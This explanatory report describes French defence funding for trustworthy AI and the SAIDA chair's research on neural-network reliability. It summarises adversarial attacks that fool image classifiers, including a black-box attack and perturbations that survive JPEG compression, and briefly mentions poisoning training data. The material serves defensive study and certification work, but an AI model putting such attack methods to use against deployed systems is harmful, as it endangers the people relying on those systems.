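# How France's defence innovation agency funds research on trustworthy and certifiable AI

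## What is the AID, and why does it want AI that can be trusted and certified?

The Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID) is the French defence ministry's innovation agency. The ministry created it on 1 September 2018 inside the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the directorate that buys and qualifies the country's weapons and equipment. The AID pays universities, public institutes and companies for work of military interest. Some of the money goes to research on machine learning for critical systems, whose failure could kill people or make a mission fail.

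About 130 officers, engineers, researchers and other staff work at the AID, under the authority of the head of the DGA. The AID has three missions, according to *Appels à projets financés par le Ministère des Armées*, a presentation by the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the civilian research funder that runs several calls with AID money. The agency steers the ministry's policy on innovation and scientific research, finds and adapts civilian inventions, and speeds the results towards the forces. Its first head, Emmanuel Chiva, came from outside the administration. He held a doctorate in biomathematics and artificial intelligence and had launched 13 companies in AI and military simulation, according to SLDinfo's *A New Head for the French Armaments Directorate* (2025).

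The AID's budget exceeds €1 billion a year, and the military spending law for 2024–2030 provides €10 billion over the period. The agency committed €1.173 billion in 2025, according to *Ouverture*, a summary of its annual report by the defence site Theatrum Belli. This included €305 million for nuclear deterrence and €244 million for aircraft and missiles. The breakdown does not list AI separately. Research projects with laboratories receive about €40 million a year across all fields. For 2026, the Sénat counted €1.4 billion in payments for defence innovation, €127 million more than the year before. That figure is not directly comparable with the €1.173 billion for 2025, which measures new commitments.

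### What a test score leaves open

Suppose a drone carries an infrared camera and a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following written rules. The network has to identify the vehicle in each image. Its engineers test it on 10,000 labelled images that they kept out of its training, and it gets 98 per cent right.

That still leaves 200 mistakes, which could all be of the same kind. If ambulances make up 2 per cent of the images, a network that labels every ambulance a truck and gets everything else right also scores 98 per cent. The figure also applies only to scenes like those in the test. An infrared camera registers heat, so a network trained on winter images, with warm engines against cold ground, may do badly in summer when the ground is as warm as the vehicle.

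A network is robust if its output stays correct when something disturbs the input, whether by chance (dust, sensor noise) or through an adversary's work. For small disturbances, robustness can be defined exactly. If a network f labels an image x correctly, and each pixel may change by at most a small amount ε, then f is robust at x when f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within those limits. The test score reflects only the network's answer on x, not its answers on the altered images. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, where each pixel may move by up to two brightness levels either way, there are 5 to the power 4,096 possible variants, a number with more than 2,800 digits, which is far too many to test one by one.

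Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. One common method feeds the network a range of values for each pixel. It then computes, layer by layer, ranges wide enough to contain every possible result, ending with a lowest and highest possible score for each type of vehicle. If "truck" cannot score below 3.1 and no other type can score above 2.6, no variant within the limits can change the label. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges widen through the layers and may include scores that no real image would produce. A proof also covers only the property that someone has specified, and it is easier to specify "every pixel within two levels of this image" than "every image of an ambulance in fog".

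Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system gave a particular output. For example, if all the tanks in the training images stood on dirt tracks and all the trucks on tarmac, a network could learn to recognise the road instead of the vehicle. It would score just as well on test images from the same exercise ground, but an operator who can see which parts of the image decided the answer might notice the error.

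The last two terms, qualification and certification, differ in who accepts the system. Qualification is the buyer's finding that the system meets its specification. The DGA might check, for example, that the network identifies vehicles at two kilometres, in rain, within a tenth of a second on the drone's own processor. Certification is an authority's finding that the system meets a safety standard, which would matter if the network's output helped to fly the aircraft. A score of 98 per cent could be part of the evidence for either finding, but would not be enough on its own. French officials do not always distinguish the two, and often write "certify" for checks that the ministry makes itself.

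### The ministry's case in 2019

The *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (Ministère des Armées, 2019), the ministry's first AI strategy, explained in September 2019 why the ministry wanted more from AI than good scores. The task force judged that AI coped badly with unfamiliar surroundings, that its results were sometimes hard to explain and that it could make gross errors. Most users therefore kept it to simple or non-critical tasks. Changing a few pixels could fool an image recogniser. The task force traced such failures to training data that did not represent the real population, to faults in the algorithms, and to hardware or software that had not been mastered well enough for its task. It also worried that an outsider could sabotage a model by tampering with its training data, making it produce a wrong result on demand.

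Their remedy was AI that is *de confiance, maîtrisée et responsable* (trustworthy, controlled and responsible). By this they meant robust and secure systems that help soldiers and commanders without being black boxes, and that leave responsibility for the action with a human. This trust was to depend on rigorous design that keeps the systems within the limits people set, and on the ministry's own ability to evaluate and certify them.

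In the task force's scheme, how much trust a system needs depends on what it does. Engineers analyse the risks at the design stage and rank the system's functions by how critical they are. They use the ranking to set a "right level" (*juste niveau*) of robustness, with requirements for development, qualification and monitoring in service. The requirements for the infrared recogniser would be light if it sorted archived pictures for an analyst and heavy if it picked out targets. For some functions, the analysis may rule out a technique or require a person to approve the output at a given step. The task force also allowed for a middle course, in which a second algorithm keeps the neural network's behaviour within bounds.

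Ministère des Armées experts then said that checking software's performance is not enough, and that the buyer must also set requirements for how engineers build it. Aviation, car, nuclear and railway companies already work like this. But the task force conceded that the existing methods and standards for critical software do not suit neural networks. An inspector can trace a requirement to particular lines of ordinary code, but not to any single one of the many numerical weights that determine a network's behaviour. The ministry was therefore asking for certification before anyone knew how to certify a neural network, and the strategy sets no minimum level of robustness.

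This gap explains the research policy. The task force recommended that academic and industrial research focus first on the technical problems of putting AI into critical systems, problems the military shares with makers of self-driving cars and operators of power grids. It planned nearly €430 million for early-stage AI studies of all kinds from 2019 to 2025. It wanted the national metrology laboratory to help design measures and test sets to evaluate the results. For weapons, it insisted that the state be able to audit both the algorithms and their training data, whether the supplier was French or foreign.

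Commanders have their own reason to want predictable machines. Bertrand Rondepierre, who runs the ministry's newer AI agency, explained it to members of parliament in a January 2025 hearing, published as Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025). If an enemy jams all radio links, nobody can approve a drone's strike as it happens. The commander has to set the conditions for firing in advance, and can answer for the outcome only if the drone then behaves as expected. Rondepierre thought AI changed the kind of proof the ministry must bring to the legal reviews that new weapons have to pass, but did not overturn the reviews themselves.

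### What is different about military use

The ministry expected to take most of its algorithms from open civilian sources. It saw a need to invest where the data and tasks have no civilian market, since companies that serve the public do not build software for military infrared, radar or sonar data. Krajecki and Serfaty (2021) presented the AID's own list in *L'Intelligence Artificielle dans les systèmes de défense*. The list adds hyperspectral cameras, which record many narrow bands of wavelength, and imaging radar, along with tasks such as merging the output of several sensors and picking out faint signals.

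A Rafale fighter produces 40 terabytes of data an hour, according to the task force, but researchers lack data that are labelled, match the intended use and are accessible to them. Rondepierre told the deputies that the ministry's data cannot circulate freely. This shortage makes it harder both to train a network and to show how reliable it is. If testers have only 20 images of a rare vehicle and the network identifies all 20 correctly, its true error rate on that vehicle could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

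The surroundings are harder too. Krajecki and Serfaty described them as not known in advance, not under control and possibly hostile. A military ground robot cannot count on satellite positioning and has to drive off-road, and an enemy has good reason to look for the few pixel changes that would fool it. On-board systems must answer fast with little electrical power and thin data links, so a drone cannot send each doubtful image to a data centre for checking. These limits favour small networks, which are easier to verify than large ones.

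Approval is also difficult because some military equipment serves for more than 50 years, while AI methods change within a few years. The task force wanted new equipment to leave room for updates over decades, but a retrained network is, strictly speaking, a new network that engineers have to test.

### From the AID's coordination cell to AMIAD

The task force made the AID responsible for coordination. The task force's plan placed a Cellule de coordination de l'intelligence artificielle de défense (CCIAD) within the agency, with about ten experts under a project director who was also AI coordinator for the whole ministry. Michaël Krajecki was the project director in 2021. The cell was to coordinate projects, spread their results, pool databases and computing, and promote the use of AI in the services. Meanwhile, the ministry drew up a guide to specifying and qualifying systems that contain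 AI.

This arrangement lasted until 2024. In *Ordre du jour*, the minister, Lecornu (2024), announced a separate agency on 8 March, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD). He compared it with the atomic energy commission of 1945 and gave sovereignty as the reason, saying France should master the technology and not depend on other powers. The agency opened on 1 May. In slides from July, AMIAD (2024) described its mission as putting AI into production and planned for 300 staff by 2026, with engineers at Bruz, near Rennes, and researchers at Palaiseau, south of Paris.

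The division of work follows from the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (2024). AMIAD answers to the minister, and its director is the ministry's technical authority on defence AI. AMIAD builds AI products, advises weapons programmes, and may label and certify defence AI. One of its cells checks whether AMIAD's own products meet requirements and also sets the method for evaluating products made by others.

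AMIAD took over the direction of defence AI research, and its research branch also runs its own teams and supports outside laboratories. The AID kept tools for funding research and assists with early-stage work, notably by arranging investment and paying for doctoral theses. The two agencies also coordinate on proposals from researchers and innovative firms. The subject of an AID grant for work on robust or explainable AI can therefore reflect AMIAD's priorities.

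It is less clear what happened to the CCIAD. AMIAD has a "coordination and coherence" cell that keeps track of the ministry's AI projects and represents defence AI inside the AID. This cell is the likely successor, since its name and tasks nearly match those of the CCIAD, but the instruction has no clause transferring the older cell. Rondepierre said only that AMIAD began with teams already in the ministry, including about fifty experts. He added that much of the €1.8 billion announced for defence AI did not move to his agency, and that many programmes stayed with the DGA.

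In February 2026, AMIAD agreed to set up a joint robotics laboratory with the engineering school ENSTA, according to Theatrum Belli's *Création d’un laboratoire dédié à l’IA et de la robotique*. It also oversees a three-year agreement with the French company Mistral AI, open to public institutes such as the aerospace laboratory ONERA, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The DGA is rewriting its contract clauses so that equipment can incorporate AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). If that succeeds, the DGA will have to qualify more AI components from more suppliers.

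Neither agency's place in the ministry is entirely settled. The Ministère des Armées announced in *Réforme du numérique au ministère* (2025) that AMIAD would join a new digital commissariat during 2026. In October 2026, *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) still presented AMIAD under its own name, which it could have kept whether or not it had joined. Theatrum Belli's summary of the AID's 2025 report covers a new logo and four types of project but no reorganisation. However, the list of thesis themes for 2026 bears the code of a DGA office, DGA/STD/TPA. Since the AID has belonged to the DGA from the start, the code could mean that this office has taken over thesis funding, or only that it handled the document.

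## How does the money reach researchers, and how much goes to trustworthy AI?

The AID provides laboratories with roughly €40 million a year for research projects through theses, ministry schools, partnerships and a grant programme called ASTRID. ANR's slides for 2026 give a budget for each and list the programmes that can develop results further.

| Instrument | Budget per year | Size of a grant |
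|---|---|---|
| Theses | €8 million | €65,000 to €130,000, about 120 a year |
| Ministry schools | €5 million | – |
| Partnerships | about €15 million | – |
| ASTRID | about €12 million | up to €400,000 |
| ASTRID Maturation (follow-on) | €5 million | up to €800,000 |
| MATHILDE (follow-on) | varies | €800,000 |
| RAPID (follow-on) | about €35 million | €750,000 on average |

The schools include ENSTA and the aerospace school ISAE. The partners include Inria (the national computing institute), the CNRS (the national research centre) and the CEA (the atomic energy commission).

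The slides do not divide any of these budgets by subject. AI is one of the AID's fifteen or so scientific fields, and trustworthy AI is one topic within it. If the fields shared the theses equally, AI would get about eight a year, but there is no evidence that they do. The best evidence on funding for trustworthy AI comes from the rules for theses and ASTRID, one call devoted to AI, and the ministry's yearly lists of topics.

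### How a thesis gets funded

If a university laboratory wants a doctoral student to work on robustness proofs for infrared image recognisers, the supervisor has to write the thesis topic, because the Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID) does not propose any. The usual route is the "classic" thesis, and the AID's *Appel à projets (AAP) 2025 thèses AID classiques* (2024) sets out the steps for a start in October 2025.

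The supervisor first emails a two- to three-page description to the AID's officer for AI, Loïc Cudennec. If Cudennec accepts the topic, he issues the file number that the laboratory needs to apply, so he alone can stop a proposal before any committee sees it. The deadline for the number was 28 February, and the full application was due on 16 March.

In June, a committee judged each thesis proposal on its science, laboratory, supervision, candidate and interest for defence, with scientific advice from the CNRS. It could accept, reject or waitlist a thesis, or redirect it to another AID thesis scheme. At this stage, an ordinary thesis could get at most half its funding from the AID. In July, a second committee could raise the grant to 100 per cent for priority topics that had found no other funder. The remaining laboratories had until 1 August to show that someone else would pay the other half.

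A half grant is worth up to €65,000 and a full one up to €130,000. A thesis supervised jointly with a British laboratory can get €145,000. The money covers all or half of the student's employment costs for 36 months, travel, conferences and training, plus 4 per cent for administration. It does not cover computers or other equipment, so a laboratory that trains large networks needs another source of computing power. Candidates must be citizens of the EU, the United Kingdom or Switzerland, with no exceptions.

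About 85 per cent of classic theses get the half grant. The €8 million budget fits this pattern, since 120 half grants would cost €7.8 million. A thesis that credits the AID has therefore usually had a second funder, often a civilian one. Aix-Marseille University, for example, told its laboratories to name the university as the likely co-funder in their 2026 applications.

Another route is the CIFRE-Défense thesis, in which the student does the research with a host company. The AID runs this scheme with the ANRT, the national association for research and technology (Agence de l'innovation de défense, *AAP 2025 thèses AID*, 2024). These applicants also need a number from the AID's officer for their field (Agence de l'innovation de défense, *Appel à projet Thèses CIFRE-Défense 2026 de l'AID*).

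The IDEES route is for odd or risky thesis ideas. Under the Agence de l'innovation de défense's *Appel à projets (AAP) 2026 thèses IDEES* (2025), applicants receive their number after filing, so no officer has to approve the topic in advance. The topic must relate to one of the ministry's innovation fields or to a published scenario of future war, such as the hacking of brain implants. The jury consists of young PhDs and trainee officers instead of established specialists, and it also scores originality and risk. The agency does not expect a co-funder, because unusual topics have trouble finding one. An untested idea for verifying networks might have a chance under IDEES, but a standard robustness thesis would suit the classic route better.

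### ONERA theses and postdocs

ONERA theses follow the classic route with two changes. ONERA's scientific directorate selects the topics before they go to the AID, using the same procedure as for all its theses. The laboratory also does not have to attach proof of co-funding, although the AID describes these theses as co-funded with ONERA.

The €40 million breakdown has no line for postdoctoral researchers, whose main opening is a job within an ASTRID project. Under ANR's 2024 rules, *Accompagnement spécifique des travaux d'intérêt Défense (ASTRID)* (2024), each postdoctoral contract should last at least 12 months, and temporary staff paid from the grant, excluding doctoral students and interns, should do less than 30 per cent of a project's work. The AID must approve any temporary researcher from outside the EU, the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and no reply within eight weeks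 counts as a refusal. This could make hiring harder for machine-learning laboratories, which often recruit abroad.

### How an ASTRID project gets funded

ASTRID funds early-stage research with both civilian and military uses. The DGA and ANR launched it in 2011. The AID now provides all the money, and ANR organises the selection. Projects last 18 to 36 months and work at technology readiness levels (TRLs) 1 to 4, on a scale from 1 (basic principle) to 9 (proven in use). A project could therefore take a robustness method from a theorem to a laboratory test on recorded infrared images, but not to equipment on a drone.

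Each project needs at least one French public research organisation, and most have fewer than five partners. Companies and the ministry's own research teams may also take part, but the ministry's teams cannot lead, and ASTRID will pay for their consumables at most. The lead scientist should spend at least 35 per cent of their research time on the project.

Applicants may discuss their idea with the ministry until the call opens. After that, discussing the proposal with the ministry's experts makes it ineligible. This is nearly the opposite of the classic thesis procedure, where an official has to approve the topic first. The 2026 call opened on 16 December 2025 and closed on 2 March, according to ANR's *The 2026 Call for Proposals ASTRID* (2025).

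Outside experts give written opinions, and a committee of researchers assesses the science, the feasibility, the team and the likely impact. Ministry representatives weigh the military need, the added value and the risk. A steering committee then proposes which projects to fund. A project could fail at this stage because its science is weak or because it has no military use.

After the award, a ministry representative follows each project alongside ANR, and the researchers need the DGA's permission to sell intellectual property that results from it.

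A successful project can apply for more money. ASTRID Maturation takes work from about TRL 3 or 4 to TRL 5 or 6 and requires a company as a partner. It is open only to work that the ministry has already funded (ANR, *The 2026 Call for Proposals ASTRID*, 2026), and only ministry representatives assess the proposals. MATHILDE offers similar support on themes that the ministry chooses from time to time.

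RAPID is for companies with fewer than 2,000 staff, alone or in a consortium, according to the Agence de l'innovation de défense's *Cahier des charges RAPID* (2026). It covers 25 to 80 per cent of a project's costs. A start-up could use it to turn a laboratory's verification method into a tool that engineers can buy. RAPID's budget is nearly three times ASTRID's, so much of the money for trustworthy AI could be going to companies, though we can't tell from the total alone.

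### The 2021 call on AI

In 2021, the AID funded an ASTRID call solely for AI, under rules set out in ANR's *Accompagnement spécifique des travaux de recherches et d'innovation défense* (2021). The call had three themes: general AI methods for defence, analysis of large data sets from different sensors, and language and speech processing.

Trustworthy AI was one of five topics under general methods. The AID wanted work on the reliability, robustness and vulnerabilities of AI, on ways to evaluate and verify it, and on formal methods. It also wanted test sets that represent real use, and ways to measure the quality of data. Explainability was a separate topic that covered every kind of AI, from hand-written rules to neural networks. The aim was to help people understand a system's advice before they act on it.

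This wording matches the problems the ministry's 2019 strategy described: unrepresentative data, image-recognition systems that a few changed pixels can fool, and results that are hard to explain.

The AID funded five projects for a total of €1,476,884, according to ANR. That is an average of about €295,000 each, just under the cap of €300,000 per project. Since any four projects together received less than €1.2 million, the fifth must have received more than €276,884. Each project on trustworthy AI therefore received between about €277,000 and €300,000. If there were two, they received between about €577,000 and €600,000 together, since the other three received less than €900,000.

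ANR does not name the five projects in its slides, so it is unclear from them how many dealt with trust. The full €1.48 million is the most that could have gone to trustworthy AI in this call, since sensor and language projects competed for the same money. The AID could also fund similar work through theses, partnerships and the general ASTRID calls, so its total spending on trustworthy AI may be higher.

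Project titles would help identify funding for trustworthy AI, but they might not be enough. ANR's *Appel à projets ASTRID* (2026) lists the projects selected in 2026, including ASTER, led by Florence Tupin, which applies statistical learning to radar images. The title shows that the project uses machine learning, but not whether it studies how reliable the results are.

By 2025 the AID had funded two special ASTRID calls on energy but only one on AI. AI researchers have otherwise had to compete in the general calls, which cover all fields.

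### What the ministry asked for, from 2021 to 2026

The AI topics in the general calls stayed close to the 2021 text for some years, then changed sharply. The table compares the AI part of each edition. There is no column for 2022.

| Topic | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Listed topic | Listed topic | Heading | Heading | Absent |
| Robustness, evaluation and verification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absent |
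| Formal methods for AI | Yes | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Explainability | Separate topic | Separate topic | Under trustworthy AI | Under trustworthy AI | Absent |
| Quality of test data | Under trustworthy AI | Separate topic | Under AI that needs little data | Under AI that needs little data | Absent |
| AI on board equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absent |
| Projects outside the listed topics | Ineligible | Ineligible | Must fit one of the call's themes | Related projects welcome | Admissible with a strong case |

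The 2023 edition, ANR's *Accompagnement spécifique des travaux d'intérêt Défense (ASTRID)* (2022), dropped the words "formal methods for AI" but kept verification on the list, so researchers could still propose proofs. It also raised the funding cap to €400,000. Projects could now pay doctoral students, which the 2021 call had not allowed, provided that the project was more than a single thesis.

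In 2024 trustworthy AI got its own heading, with explainability listed under it. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, also got its own heading. The ministry wanted generative AI that could run on military equipment and ways to detect AI-made content, but it did not ask for ways to verify language models.

The case for trustworthy AI is strongest in the 2025 edition, ANR's *Accompagnement spécifique des travaux de Recherche d'Intérêt Défense* (2025). Its introduction to the AI theme describes a difficult compromise for the ministry, which wants to take up open civilian inventions but also has to qualify systems that use statistical methods for critical or sensitive tasks. Applicants had to show that they had good data, consider the EU's AI Act, and separate civilian innovation from purely military work, which the Act does not cover.

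A year later, the heading no longer appeared in the DGA's *Axes thématiques 2026*, which sets three priorities for AI: AI that brings breakthroughs in engineering, AI that lets groups of machines solve problems together, and AI that analyses and generates content. The document describes its AI pages as part of the ASTRID call, but it also serves as the list of thesis themes, so the change probably affects both.

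Related topics remain in other fields. According to the cybersecurity pages, researchers who use AI for cyber defence should make its results explainable and address the security of the AI itself. The pages on information engineering include software validation and formal methods, and those on humans and systems mention trust in technology. These topics cover only part of what is missing. A project on explaining why an AI flagged a network intrusion would fit well under cybersecurity, but one on whether a drone's camera still recognises vehicles in fog does not clearly fit any of the fields.

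### Why the heading may have gone

The ministry may care less about trustworthy AI than it did. The new introduction supports this reading, as it mentions adopting AI quickly and gaining an advantage that surprises competitors. The 2025 passage on qualifying statistical systems is also gone. But the ministry still wants groups of robots that keep working when some fail or messages get lost, and that carry out complex missions under human control. It will struggle to use such robots if it cannot show how they behave.

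Another possibility is that the work has moved to AMIAD, which now directs defence AI research. Applicants to the 2025 call were already told to consider the missions of both agencies. But the 2026 list does not mention a transfer, and AMIAD's role would not by itself explain why the AID stopped listing the topic for outside laboratories.

A change of staff is a weaker explanation. Michaël Krajecki and Véronique Serfaty were the AID's contacts for the 2021 call, and Cudennec is the contact for 2026. But Cudennec already held the post in December 2024, and the 2025 edition still had the heading.

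The most likely explanation is that the ministry reorganised the whole AI theme around uses. The headings for AI that needs little data and for AI on board equipment disappeared at the same time, although the forces still need both. All of these had belonged to the theme of general methods, which the 2026 list no longer has. The AI section also shrank from about four pages to fewer than two, which left less room for detail. The ministry did stop asking for trustworthy AI directly, but on this reading it did not single the topic out.

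The change matters less than it would have in 2023, when projects outside the listed topics were ineligible. In 2026 the ministry promises to consider such proposals favourably, but asks for a particularly strong case for funding them. The laboratory with the infrared recogniser could make that case, or it could present its robustness proofs as part of a project on object recognition, which is still a priority. If many teams do the latter, research on trustworthy AI could continue under project titles that do not mention trust.

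## What have the funded researchers done, and what did they find?

The most detailed results come from SAIDA, a research chair on the security of AI that the AID and ANR jointly funded at Inria in Rennes from 2020 to 2024. Its researchers developed a fast way to estimate very small failure rates in neural networks. The method works well for random noise but gives much weaker assurance against an attacker who searches for flaws. The researchers also built attacks that fool image classifiers, including one that needs no knowledge of how the classifier works.

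### The four AI chairs

In 2019 ANR opened a competition for 40 AI chairs, each giving a researcher money to build a team. The AID could co-finance four of them on its own themes, according to ANR's *Research and teaching chairs in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Researchers from the four chairs presented their work at a defence conference in June 2021, and the French AI association, AFIA (2021), summarised the conference in its October bulletin.

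One chair, ADSIL, aims to prevent collisions by using deep learning to detect and classify underwater sounds from animals and human activity. NoRDF extracts complex information from text, for example to check facts or analyse both sides of a controversy. SourcesSay links data held in different formats, such as spreadsheets and web pages, and records where each item came from so users can judge how far to trust it. Only SAIDA, led by Teddy Furon, is about whether the AI itself is reliable.

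SAIDA received €590,440 over 48 months (ANR, *Security of AI for Defense Applications*), about twice the average grant in the 2021 ASTRID call on AI. ANR's record does not show how much each of the two funders paid, but Furon's laboratory, IRISA (2020), confirms that the AID paid part of it. The chairs credit their funders differently. *SourcesSay* (Manolescu, 2021) names ANR and the DGA as the funders of Manolescu's chair, so a search for the AID's name alone would miss it.

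Furon distinguishes reliable systems, which keep working when chance disturbs their data, from secure ones, which keep working when somebody attacks them. People often confuse the two properties. In *SAIDA*, his slides for the 2021 conference, he warned that robustness to harmless disturbances gives a false sense of security. In AFIA's July 2021 bulletin, he treated defence as a special case because its engineers have to assume from the start that an enemy will try to deceive the system or tamper with its training data.

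LinkMedia's *SAIDA* lists a postdoctoral researcher and four doctoral students on the team. Two of the students worked on attacks at Inria, one on robustness to uncertainty at the defence company Thales, and one on machine learning with encrypted data at the start-up Zama.

### Why plain testing is too slow

Suppose the DGA wants to check that random sensor noise will make the infrared recogniser mislabel a particular image of a truck less than once in a million tries. The simplest test is to add random noise to the image, run the network, and repeat.

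If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, that chance drops to 5 per cent after about 2,996,000 runs. So it takes about 3 million runs without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million, and more if a single run fails.

At a thousandth of a second per run, this would take 50 minutes for one image. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten billion would take nearly a year. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/p, so plain testing is impractical for very rare failures.

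### How the SAIDA method finds rare failures

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a method from reliability engineering, a field that estimates how often structures will fail. The researchers credit the SAIDA chair, and Karim Tit, a student at Thales, also had a doctoral grant from the AID.

Their method does not wait for a failure to turn up by chance. It moves towards one in small steps, and uses the number of steps to work out how rare the failure is. For the truck image, it works like this:

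1. The tester chooses a statistical model of the noise and makes a few noisy copies of the image. Two are enough.
2. The network scores each copy. The tester subtracts the score for "truck" from the highest score for any other vehicle. A negative result means that the network is still right, and a positive one that it is wrong.
3. The tester discards the copy with the lowest result, which is the one furthest from failure. Its result becomes the bar that any new copy has to clear.
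4. To replace it, the tester duplicates a surviving copy and nudges it with a little more random noise, typically 40 times in a row. Any nudge that would take the new copy below the bar is cancelled.
5. The tester repeats steps 3 and 4. If even the lowest result becomes positive, the network has failed, and the number of steps gives an estimate of the failure rate. If a preset number of steps goes by first, the network passes for that image.

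With two copies, each step raises the threshold so that, on average, only about two-thirds as many noisy images would exceed it. These reductions multiply, so the method reaches tiny probabilities quickly. If the true failure rate were one in a million, the method would find a failure after about 28 steps on average, and within 38 steps at least 95 per cent of the time. A network that completes 38 steps without a failure therefore passes at 95 per cent confidence. With 40 nudges per step, that takes about 1,500 runs instead of 3 million.

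The advantage grows as failures get rarer. Tit and colleagues calculated that 64 steps are enough to rule out a failure probability of one in ten billion at 99 per cent confidence, and 167 steps are enough for one in 10³⁰. An earlier version of the technique typically used about 1,000 copies and replaced all of them at every step. According to the paper, the new version needs about 10,000 times fewer runs.

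The confidence level is exact only if each new copy is independent of the one it came from. That would take an unlimited number of nudges, so forty is a practical compromise.

### What the tests showed

Tit and colleagues first compared their method with formal verification on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its 45 small networks replace a two-gigabyte table of advice such as "strong left" or "weak right". They checked each network against five rules, for a total of 225 cases, and used a toolset called ERAN for the formal verification.

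ERAN settled 219 cases. It proved that the network followed the rule in 107 of them, and the sampling method agreed on all 107. In the other 112, the network could break the rule. The sampling method found violations in 103 of these but missed them in nine, even though the researchers had set it to look for failures as rare as one in 10⁵⁰. It also gave an answer in the six cases ERAN could not settle, and found a violation in four.

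The paper attributes the nine mistakes to even rarer failures. The 40 nudges may also have been too few to reach an isolated pocket of failures. Nine wrong passes in 112 is a serious weakness for collision avoidance, and repeating the test would not have exposed it, because ten repeat runs gave the same answers.

The second comparison used handwritten digits and DeepPoly, a faster proof method that computes safe ranges layer by layer. The table shows the share of images each method passed and its average time per image. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of the full brightness range.

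| Largest change to each pixel | Passed by DeepPoly | Time | Passed by sampling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 5.7 s | 99% | 1.0 s |
| 0.03 | 62% | 5.9 s | 97% | 1.0 s |
| 0.06 | 28% | 8.1 s | 93% | 1.0 s |
| 0.1 | 22% | 8.8 s | 85% | 1.0 s |

DeepPoly passes an image only if no change within the limits can alter the label, but it also rejects many safe images because its ranges are too wide. The sampling method passes an image if random changes almost never alter the label. At 0.1, the share of images that are safe against every possible change is therefore between 22 and 85 per cent. A buyer worried about sensor noise could reasonably use the higher figure, but one worried about an enemy can count only on the lower figure, because an attacker does not pick pixels at random and needs just one change that works.

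The method's main advantage is that it works on networks too large for most proof tools, because it needs only the network's outputs. Tit and colleagues tested it on two standard photo classifiers, using 100 images that each classifier had labelled correctly. With changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, 81 per cent of the images passed for ResNet50 and 71 per cent for the smaller MobileNet. At 0.06, the shares fell to 59 and 50 per cent. Each image took between 14 and 34 seconds on a data-centre processor. The threshold for passing was one failure in 10¹⁵, so a network could still be very unlikely to fail on an image that did not pass.

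Tit and colleagues noted two limits of the method. Its steps must run one after another, so it makes poor use of graphics processors, which can do many calculations at once. It also ignores the network's gradients, which show which pixel changes would affect the output most.

In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (2024), Tit and Furon took up the idea of using more information about the network. They first run an attack to find where failures lie, then concentrate the random samples there and correct the estimate for this bias. The method gave accurate estimates on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour pictures. But it depends on the attack finding the right places, and it cannot handle images as large as those in the 2021 test. The work continues Tit's AID-funded research, but that alone does not show that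 the AID funded this paper.

### How easily can someone fool a classifier?

SAIDA's other main line of work was on attacks. Furon's slides present three results.

The first concerns image search, where a system finds the stored pictures most similar to a query. An attacker wants to alter the query slightly so that the thousandth-best match comes out first. The researchers found that this gets easier as the data's local intrinsic dimensionality rises. This measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. In two dimensions, the thousandth neighbour is typically about 32 times as far away as the nearest. In 50 dimensions it is only about 15 per cent further away, so a small change to the query can reorder the results. The theory agreed with experiments on three collections, the largest with a billion items. This suggests that part of the weakness comes from the data,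 and that better training may not remove it.

The second result shows that attacks on image classifiers can survive being saved as ordinary image files. Many published attacks change pixels by fractions of a brightness level, but these files store only whole levels, and simple rounding often makes the attack fail. SAIDA's researchers found a way to round the values that keeps the classifier fooled, for both PNG and compressed JPEG files. In one example, the classifier still labelled a picture of a shopping cart as a basset hound after compression. The attack needed no more distortion with this rounding than before.

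The third, an attack called SurFree, is designed for an attacker who knows nothing about the network and sees only the label it gives each image. Earlier attacks of this kind took about 5,000 queries per image. Furon reported that SurFree reached fairly low distortion for 44 per cent of images within 500 queries, against 32 per cent for the best of three rivals. With 2,000 queries, the figures were 73 and 70 per cent. One rival overtook SurFree at around 3,750 queries, so SurFree's advantage is speed.

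For the DGA, this means that keeping a network's design secret is poor protection if an enemy can query the network, as someone who captured a drone with a working recogniser might be able to do. Thibault Maho, a doctoral student on the chair, wrote his thesis on such threats. Its summary on IRISA's site covers attacks on the training data, the model and the images the model receives, and describes the case where the attacker cannot see inside the model as the realistic one.

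### ONERA, Inria, the CNRS and the CEA

ONERA had the equivalent of more than 30 full-time staff working on AI in 2021, according to AFIA. They were building software, experimental platforms and data sets, including simulated and radar scenes. They also used deep learning for camera-based navigation, where a wrong output could crash an aircraft.

It is unclear how much of this work the AID paid for. The agency co-funds some theses at ONERA, but the money could also have come from civil aviation bodies, European programmes or ONERA's own budget. The defence ministry's supervision of ONERA is therefore not enough to show that the AID funded a particular ONERA paper on verifying a neural network.

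The same caution applies to the AID's partners. Krajecki and Serfaty listed an AI agreement with Inria from December 2019 and a general agreement with the CNRS from September 2020. A further CNRS agreement, on AI studies, was close to signature in May 2021. The CEA had a general partnership that included joint action on the European Defence Fund. The agreements were meant to support selected projects and keep the ministry informed of the state of research, including on the safety of AI systems. SAIDA was based at Inria but funded through the chairs competition, so its results do not show what the Inria agreement produced.

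The CEA's best-known contributions are PyRAT and PARTICUL, two tools from its List institute. CEA (2023) presented both in slides about its part in SAIF, a project in France's national research programme. PyRAT proves properties of a network using the same principle as the method of ranges described earlier, which engineers have used on critical software and hardware for decades.

### The 2025 AI security challenge

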